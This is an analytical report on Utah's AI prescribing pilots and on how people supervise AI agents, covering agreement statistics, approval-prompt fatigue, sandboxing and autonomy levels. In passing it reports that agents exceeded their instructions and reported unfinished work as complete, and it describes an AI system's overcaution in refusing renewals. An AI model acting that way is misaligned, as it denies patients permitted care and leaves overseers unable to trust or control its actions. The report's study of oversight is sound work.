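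Reviewing a prescription after it is issued is safer for renewals than for most other prescriptions. The patient already takes the drug, so one more day of it will seldom do serious harm, and a physician who finds a mistake the next day can still keep the patient from taking nearly all of a 90-day supply. That advantage disappears if the physician finds the mistake a month later or never reviews the case.

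The state later made it harder to leave phase 1. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must approve the move. This is a clear improvement, because 250 successful renewals of cholesterol drugs provide little evidence about the safety of renewing blood thinners.

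The pilot was still in phase 1 in August 2026, according to *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* in Fierce Healthcare. Its first term ran until October, and the office says any extension requires a new decision. None of the results published so far come from renewals the AI issued without a physician's prior approval.

### The results published in May

In May 2026 Utah released results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The published percentages correspond to roughly the following numbers per 1,000 requests.

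| AI's decision | Reviewing physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed (91%) | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information (9%) | 65 |
| Pass to a physician | Agreed (69%) | 193 |
| Pass to a physician | Found this too cautious (31%) | 87 |

Doctronic's own physicians did the review, and the state has begun an independent one. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small but doesn't give its size. If the sample included 250 requests, physicians reviewed about 180 recommended renewals, and the margin of error for the 91% figure is about four percentage points.

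The state also published a higher figure: in 97% of recommended renewals, either the first physician thought renewal appropriate or a second one did after the first wanted more information. The second reviews could only raise the agreement rate, because cases where the first physician had agreed did not get one. If a second physician had reviewed those cases and objected to 5% of them, both physicians would have agreed on renewal in only about 86% of all cases.

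Even the 91% measures agreement more than safety. If the chatbot fails to ask about a symptom, the physician may not know about it either, and both will approve the renewal. The experiments on automation bias suggest that a physician who sees the AI's recommendation first may also accept it too readily.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that Doctronic used a published scale of medical risk to analyse early disagreements between its AI and physicians, and placed them between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". About three months after the launch, neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is mildly reassuring, but it mostly reflects how well the AI worked together with the physicians, who could stop bad renewals before they reached a pharmacy.

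Outside testers who tried to trick the system found weaknesses, but the office thought these unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had left most of that measurement for later phases. To show a benefit, the state would need to compare how often Doctronic's patients and similar patients elsewhere run out of medication.

The system's caution can also harm patients, who may miss doses while they wait for a physician. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could adjust the system to approve more renewals. But the state called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The physicians' 91% agreement applies to the more cautious version, so it would be weaker evidence for an adjusted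 one.

### Where the 99.2% came from

Before the launch, Doctronic cited a much higher agreement rate of 99.2%. That figure comes from a study of 500 urgent-care video visits, which the company described in its proposal to the state. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 496 of the visits. Both of Doctronic's founders were among the study's authors.

The two rates measure different tasks, so the drop from 99.2% to 91% does not show that the AI got worse. Urgent care mostly deals with new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on how a patient has done on a drug over months or years. "Matching" can also be a loose standard, since the AI's leading diagnosis agreed with the clinician's in only 81% of the visits. In many cases, the two must have reached the same treatment from different diagnoses. Such a match may be harmless when the treatment is rest and fluids, but it is poor evidence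 that the AI can tell when a heart drug has become dangerous.

### What a small sample can miss

The study reported no clinical hallucinations (invented medical facts) in its 500 visits. A result of zero is less reassuring than it sounds. If the true rate of some error is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ *n*, a result statisticians call the rule of three. A test with no serious errors in 500 cases is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 ÷ 500, or 0.6%. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include about 600 serious errors.

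By the same rule, if the first 250 patients each have one renewal and physicians find no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If they find none across all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, it could still be as high as 0.24%, or about 1 in 400. To show that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the pilot would need about 3,000 renewals in a row without a serious error.

Random sampling in phase 3 finds rare errors slowly. Suppose that 1 renewal in 1,000 is wrong and physicians review 5% of renewals. About 1 renewal in 20,000 is then both wrong and reviewed (0.001 × 0.05), so reviewers encounter the first wrong one after about 20,000 renewals on average. By then, about 19 other patients have received a wrong renewal that nobody checked. Reviewing 10% would halve the number of renewals to 10,000. If physicians reviewed 5% but recognised only 60% of the errors they saw,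 the number would rise to about 33,000.

Pharmacists, patients and their regular doctors may notice some errors sooner, and the company must report any harm it learns of. But a stroke in a patient with badly controlled blood pressure may look like the natural course of the disease, so its link to a renewal two months earlier may go unnoticed. Physicians could find more errors with the same effort if they reviewed a larger share of renewals for the riskiest drugs and a smaller share of those for allergy tablets.

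### The doctors' objections and the state's reply

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. Its members objected that they had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They also argued that every renewal requires clinical judgment, because a patient may have developed side effects, started an interacting drug or stopped benefiting from the treatment.

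The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that practising medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a physician approved every renewal in phase 1. It also reminded the board that its role was advisory and invited it to review the data and future proposals. The two sides have since set up a joint working group.

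The state's reply is convincing about phase 1, since a pilot in which a physician approves everything is not much riskier than an ordinary refill service. But the board was mainly worried about later phases, and for those the state promised only to demonstrate safety first. The board also compared the AI with careful renewals, while the state's memorandum describes many real ones as hurried. A trial could settle how AI renewals compare with ordinary ones by having independent physicians judge a mixture of both without knowing which were which.

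The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, argued in June that agreement rates alone do not establish safety and that physicians may trust the AI too much. It opposed any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence, including evidence on whether the AI misses important problems, wrongly refuses renewals or works less well for underserved patients. The results published in May do not provide adequate evidence on any of these points.

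Responsibility for harm was also unclear. Doctronic's terms of service had disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed removing the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. It now says that companies must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves, and that every prescription carries a licensed physician's name. Patients can still sue, but the named physician may never have looked at their case. Under the original agreement, the state will not discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on renewals if she had no direct contact with the patient.

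### New prescriptions for acne

In October 2026 the state went beyond renewals when it allowed Nolla Health, a start-up, to pilot an AI system that diagnoses mild to moderate acne and issues the first prescription. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), adult patients fill in a questionnaire, scan their faces with a phone and get a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. The AI can prescribe only approved creams and other topical treatments, not pills, and it must turn away or refer patients who are pregnant or have severe acne.

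Two physicians must independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For up to 500 more patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards. In the third stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or a referral to a physician. To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. After a severe adverse event, physicians would again have to approve every prescription in advance.

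These rules are stricter than Doctronic's original ones, especially the numerical threshold and the automatic return to prior approval. But whether a system meets the threshold depends on how the company counts agreement. With Doctronic's figures, a system would score 91% and fail if only the first physician's opinion counted, but score 97% and pass if either physician's approval was enough. Having two physicians judge each case independently can also show how often doctors disagree, which Doctronic's published results do not.

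A first prescription requires more judgment than a renewal, because nobody has examined the patient and tried the drug on her before. Acne is still a sensible place to start, because the patient can see whether a cream works and can easily stop using it if it irritates her skin.

The October expansion also included August AI, which will renew prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which will design pelvic floor exercise plans for women. Neither had begun by 8 October, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). An earlier agreement with Legion Health covers renewals of psychiatric drugs other than antipsychotics. The Utah Department of Commerce says the AI must hand the patient over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts or signs of mania.

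*Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (KPCW, 2026) reported that the state also signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and other organisations to test tools and report back. Independent evaluators are to examine records of the AI's decisions and try to break its safeguards. Their work could provide some of the evidence the American College of Physicians asked for, provided they can publish unfavourable results.

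### Other states and the federal question

Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI companies, and lawmakers in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). Arizona has a waiver programme too, and Doctronic has spoken to regulators there. A licence would be a bigger step than a waiver, because Utah can end a pilot at any time for any reason.

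No state can waive federal law, however. Doctronic regards its system as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, but some experts think it is a medical device that needs FDA permission. The company's executives would not say whether they had asked for it. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, also raised the question of whether the system in Nolla's acne pilot is a device. If the FDA decided that these systems were devices, the companies might have to meet its evidence requirements even if Utah was satisfied with the pilots' results.

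## Which lessons apply to AI agents

Doctronic's system in Utah follows a fixed sequence of steps that ends in one kind of decision, while an AI agent may choose a different sequence for every patient. Some of what hospitals learned from older software still applies to agents, but some depended on features that agents lack. Much of the evidence on how people supervise agents comes from programming, where agents are already common.

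### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by the role left to the user. Suppose a routine blood test shows high potassium in a woman who takes spironolactone, a drug that can raise it. High potassium can disturb the heart's rhythm, but damaged blood cells in the sample can also cause a false reading. Somebody has to repeat the test soon and decide whether to stop the drug in the meantime.

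| Doctor's role | What the agent does | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Finds earlier results or drafts a message on request | Plans the follow-up and carries it out |
| Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does part of the work | Edits the plan, does the other parts and can take over at any time |
| Consultant | Plans and carries out the follow-up, and asks for her view at key points | Gives directions but does not do the steps herself |
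| Approver | Orders the repeat test and books a visit, but needs a signature to stop the drug | Accepts or refuses the few steps that need her approval |
| Observer | Does everything, including stopping the drug | Reads the log and can shut the agent down |

Feng's "approver" has less control than the name suggests. In the first phase of Utah's pilot, a physician approves every renewal, but under Feng's scheme the agent contacts the approver only about consequential actions and problems it cannot solve. If the agent attributes the high reading to a damaged sample and closes the case, the doctor may never be asked to approve anything. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may struggle to tell which actions are consequential.

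The same agent could appear in every row of the table, because its developer can choose how much autonomy to give it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a procedure for the oil company ExxonMobil. Reviewers rate what an agent can do from C1 to C5 and what it may do from A1 to A5. The first rating sets the maximum for the second. One of the company's agents can find and repair gaps in drilling data by itself (C4) but works under supervision (A3) because a bad repair could corrupt other data. Another can complete analyses of oil-field reports (C3) but only gives advice (A2).

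*The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels for medical agents. An assisted agent makes suggestions, and a clinician confirms every decision. A cooperative agent breaks a task into steps and uses tools, but a clinician reviews its output before anyone acts on it. A fully autonomous agent runs a whole workflow and passes exceptions to a human. According to the paper, no current system fully reaches the top level. IDx-DR issues one result rather than running a workflow, so it is not a counterexample. Three levels may be too few, because the approver's agent falls between the second and third, where the hardest decisions about permission arise.

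### Approval prompts and lost attention

Coding agents write and run software, and many ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. As with drug alerts, most of these prompts concern harmless actions, and users can clear them with a click. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off.

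Doctors override drug alerts about as often as people approve AI agents' commands. The approval rate is just as hard to interpret as the override rate, because nearly all the commands may have deserved approval. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one approval prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6%), while an automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused only six commands that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943 (89.6%).

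The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. Anthropic also sells the agent and gains when it runs longer without interruption, and it does not report how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the experiment. Even so, a 13.6% refusal rate is very low for commands that were meant to be obviously dangerous. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. That looks like alert fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have approved commands quickly from the start.

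Even careful people seem to approve agents' actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action this way, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Checking finished work and checking actions are evidently separate habits. A doctor might closely read an agent's note on the potassium result without noticing that the agent had already sent the patient a message. Developers who were aware of security or privacy problems were more likely to often approve actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of the others). These are self-reports from volunteers, so the exact percentages matter less than the lack of any protective effect from careful code review or awareness of the problems.

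One remedy is to send fewer prompts. A sandbox is a closed area in which an agent's commands can do only limited damage, so they need no approval. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut prompts by 84%. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and the sandbox removes 840 harmless ones, the user sees one dangerous prompt in 160. Hospitals get the same improvement by removing weak alerts. However, the other 159 prompts still waste the user's time, and the sandbox protects her only if somebody has set its limits correctly.

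Prompts could also be easier to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompts were too uninformative to judge, often because they showed a command but not its effect. Plans are easier to understand, and Claude Code's users reject 39% of them. Some of these rejections probably reflect taste more than danger, but people are at least reading the plans. A doctor could sensibly approve "repeat the test today, pause spironolactone until the result, phone the patient", but she could not judge fifteen database commands. Her approval of the plan would not cover what the agent does if the patient doesn't answer the phone.

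Letting users set standing permissions has been less successful. In a small study for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. Based on interviews and a survey, Salerno, Gao and colleagues warn in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software should not treat it as a preference. They also describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules users wrote in advance blocked fewer excessive actions than case-by-case approval or automated review did.

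Experienced users seem to supervise agents differently from new ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 previous sessions did so in more than 40%. But interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to around 9% of the agent's turns. Experienced users may be watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong. This is reasonable for a programming task when the user is at her desk and can restore an earlier version, but a doctor with another patient in the room cannot watch an agent work.

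### Can a general agent have a narrow permission?

Most medical devices that act alone were authorized for one narrow task. An agent built on a general model can attempt thousands of tasks, and success on one may not carry over to another. In *Grounding Clinical AI Competency in Human Cognition Through the Clinical World Model*, Safavi-Naini, Meftah and colleagues (2026) describe clinical work along eight dimensions, including the condition, the care setting, the task and the authority given to the AI. These combine in billions of ways, and the researchers argue that success in one combination is minimal evidence of success in another.

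Their argument is probably too strong. In an analysis they cite, fewer than 6% of radiology models performed as well when tested elsewhere, but the area under the curve fell by only 8% on average, so much of the performance carried over. A hospital that took the argument literally could not rely on any test, even one run on its own wards the month before. Epic's sepsis model is a good reason to test an agent locally, but not to ignore results from elsewhere.

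A more practical way to limit an agent is to limit its tools. Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from its agency, which is what it is able to act on. An agent that can order blood tests but has no access to prescribing cannot stop the spironolactone, even if its reasoning is poor. It could therefore work unsupervised within a small area, much as an insulin pump does.

This works less well for tools that produce language. If the agent can write freely to patients, it can tell the woman to stop taking her tablets, and she may do so without any change to her prescription. The hospital would have to restrict the messages too, for example to approved templates. Salerno and colleagues similarly distinguish between what an agent is technically allowed to do and what its user intended, and a list of permitted tools covers only what is technically allowed.

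Feng and colleagues also propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy for an agent with a particular model, set of tools and setting. Changing any of these could require renewing the certificate. This would make the regulation of agents more like that of medical devices, although the certificate would describe how the agent involves its user and would not establish that its decisions were good.

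### Which agent tasks have feedback

An insulin pump can correct a poor dose because new glucose readings keep arriving. Some agent tasks have this kind of feedback, but many don't.

| Agent's task | What would reveal a mistake | Can staff undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Changing software | A failed test, often within minutes | Usually, by restoring the earlier version |
| Repeating a potassium test | The new result, often the same day | No, but the harm is one extra blood sample |
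| Adjusting a blood pressure drug | Home readings over days or weeks | Usually, unless the patient has already fainted and fallen |
| Closing an abnormal result as harmless | Often nothing until the patient becomes ill | Only if somebody notices in time |
| Adding a diagnosis to the record | Often nothing, and other clinicians may copy it | Only partly, once others have relied on it |

The two ExxonMobil agents differ in the same way. One repairs drilling data, and staff can check the data against a reliable source and reverse most repairs. The other gives advice about oil wells. Staff have no such check on this advice, and they cannot easily undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is underground. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave the first agent more freedom.

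In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions, an AI model classified only 0.8%, or about 8,000, as irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly half the sample, so the figure is weak evidence about medicine, where even a reversible action can harm a patient before anyone reverses it.

Paperwork can also be risky. *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 20 people in the United States who build, introduce or use medical AI. The co-founder of a healthcare AI company warned that letting AI write patients' histories into permanent records without review would eventually cause terrible mistakes. A professor of medicine thought a moderate error rate might be tolerable in primary care, where a follow-up visit allows a correction, but not in an emergency department.

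### How agents differ from older software

The strongest argument for treating agents differently is that they can use context that fixed rules ignored. For example, an agent that read the orders and notes could recognize that a patient was only switching from one blood thinner to another, which the software in Leuven missed. If agents raised fewer false alarms, acting would more often be safer than advising. This advantage is plausible but needs to be measured for each task, because newer models do not always raise fewer false alarms.

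Long chains of steps pull the other way. If an agent completes each step correctly with probability *q*, and an error at any step spoils the result, its chance of completing *n* steps is

*q*ⁿ

An AI agent that is 95% accurate at each step completes ten steps correctly about 60% of the time. At 99%, it does so about 90% of the time. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (Ranisch and Salloch, 2026) adds that when one agent's output feeds the next, errors compound and the system becomes harder to certify. A misread potassium value could lead to the wrong diagnosis and then the wrong treatment, even though each later step looks reasonable.

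The formula underestimates how well an agent does if it corrects its own mistakes. An agent that is 95% accurate but repairs four out of five errors before moving on does as well as one that is 99% accurate and repairs none. But it needs independent evidence to find its errors, such as a second blood sample. Rereading the first result won't reveal that the sample was damaged if nobody recorded the damage.

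Agents can also give different answers to the same question. The professor of medicine described asking a system which clinical trials a patient could join; it sometimes listed four and sometimes none. McDonald's reminder rules would have given the same answer every time. An agent with a 90% chance of passing a test once has only a 12% chance of passing it 20 times in a row, so testers have to run each case repeatedly.

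Updates can also break a working system, as when a changed drug code broke the thyroid reminder in Boston. With an agent, the developer may also replace the model, and a model that is better on average can still be worse at one hospital's task. Developers told Wu and colleagues that some agents had exceeded their instructions or reported unfinished work as complete, so a hospital would need an action log that the agent cannot edit.

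### Advise, act within bounds, or earn permission

Nearly all the people Aránguiz Dias and colleagues interviewed said that the systems they knew needed human oversight. The interviews took place between August and December 2025, before Utah's pilot began, and included few frontline clinicians with little experience of AI. The interviews are more useful for understanding why people hold each position than for estimating how many do.

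A research director in federal health IT wanted "AI in the loop", in which the software monitors and summarises while humans make every decision. The company co-founder said that society has no appropriate framework for letting a system that is sometimes wrong act when the stakes are high. One doctoral student doubted that people would ever want agents to go from diagnosing a patient to prescribing a drug, but within about a year Utah approved a pilot that does this for acne. Ranisch and Salloch take the milder view that full independence will be unsuitable in many care settings.

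If AI only gives advice, a responsible person stays in charge, and that person may know something the software doesn't. But this approach relies on reviewers who, in the experiments, missed many errors and sometimes replaced right answers with wrong ones. Its supporters should reconsider if a randomised trial found that an agent with limited authority to act alone caused serious harm less often than the same agent with a clinician approving each step. The trial would have to be large enough to detect rare disasters, because the clinician is there to prevent them.

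One argument for letting agents act on bounded tasks is that harm can follow when clinicians ignore good advice or follow only part of it, as they often did at Penda's clinics. Interviewees broadly agreed that agents should start with low-stakes work, such as billing and requests for insurers' approval. But insurance requests are not always low-stakes, because mishandling one can delay a patient's treatment.

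Supporters of bounded action also have to show that the agent needs to act rather than recommend. One interviewee described an assistant for programming deep brain stimulators, implants that treat disorders such as Parkinson's disease. It cut the clinician's time per patient from fifteen minutes to five, and the clinician still reviewed the settings before they took effect. If having clinicians quickly sign pre-filled orders got the right treatment to as many patients as an agent acting alone, much of the case for autonomy would disappear. The case would also weaken if independent checks kept finding harm from actions inside the agreed limits.

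Others would let an agent do more as measured evidence of its performance accumulates. A physician who researches AI said that removing humans would require serious evaluation that nobody had yet done, and that this would be extremely difficult for several agents working together. Zheng and colleagues suggest starting an agent as an adviser, letting it act under supervision once the organisation is confident in it, and moving it back if conditions change. Utah's phased release follows the same principle.

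With this approach, nobody has to settle in advance how good agents will become. But it requires evidence on measures that matter, and the professor of medicine thought the field did not yet know which ones did. It also takes time. A clinic with 20 abnormal results each working day would need about seven months to reach the 3,000 error-free cases needed to show a serious error rate below 1 in 1,000. If the developer replaced the model every three months, the clinic would never reach 3,000 unless evidence from the old model counted towards the new one.

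Advocates of gradually giving AI agents more permission to act would have to change their plan if good performance under supervision did not reliably predict good performance without it, or if each update made an agent's earlier record unreliable. Hospitals can start testing the second possibility now by running old and new models many times on the same stored cases and comparing their serious errors.
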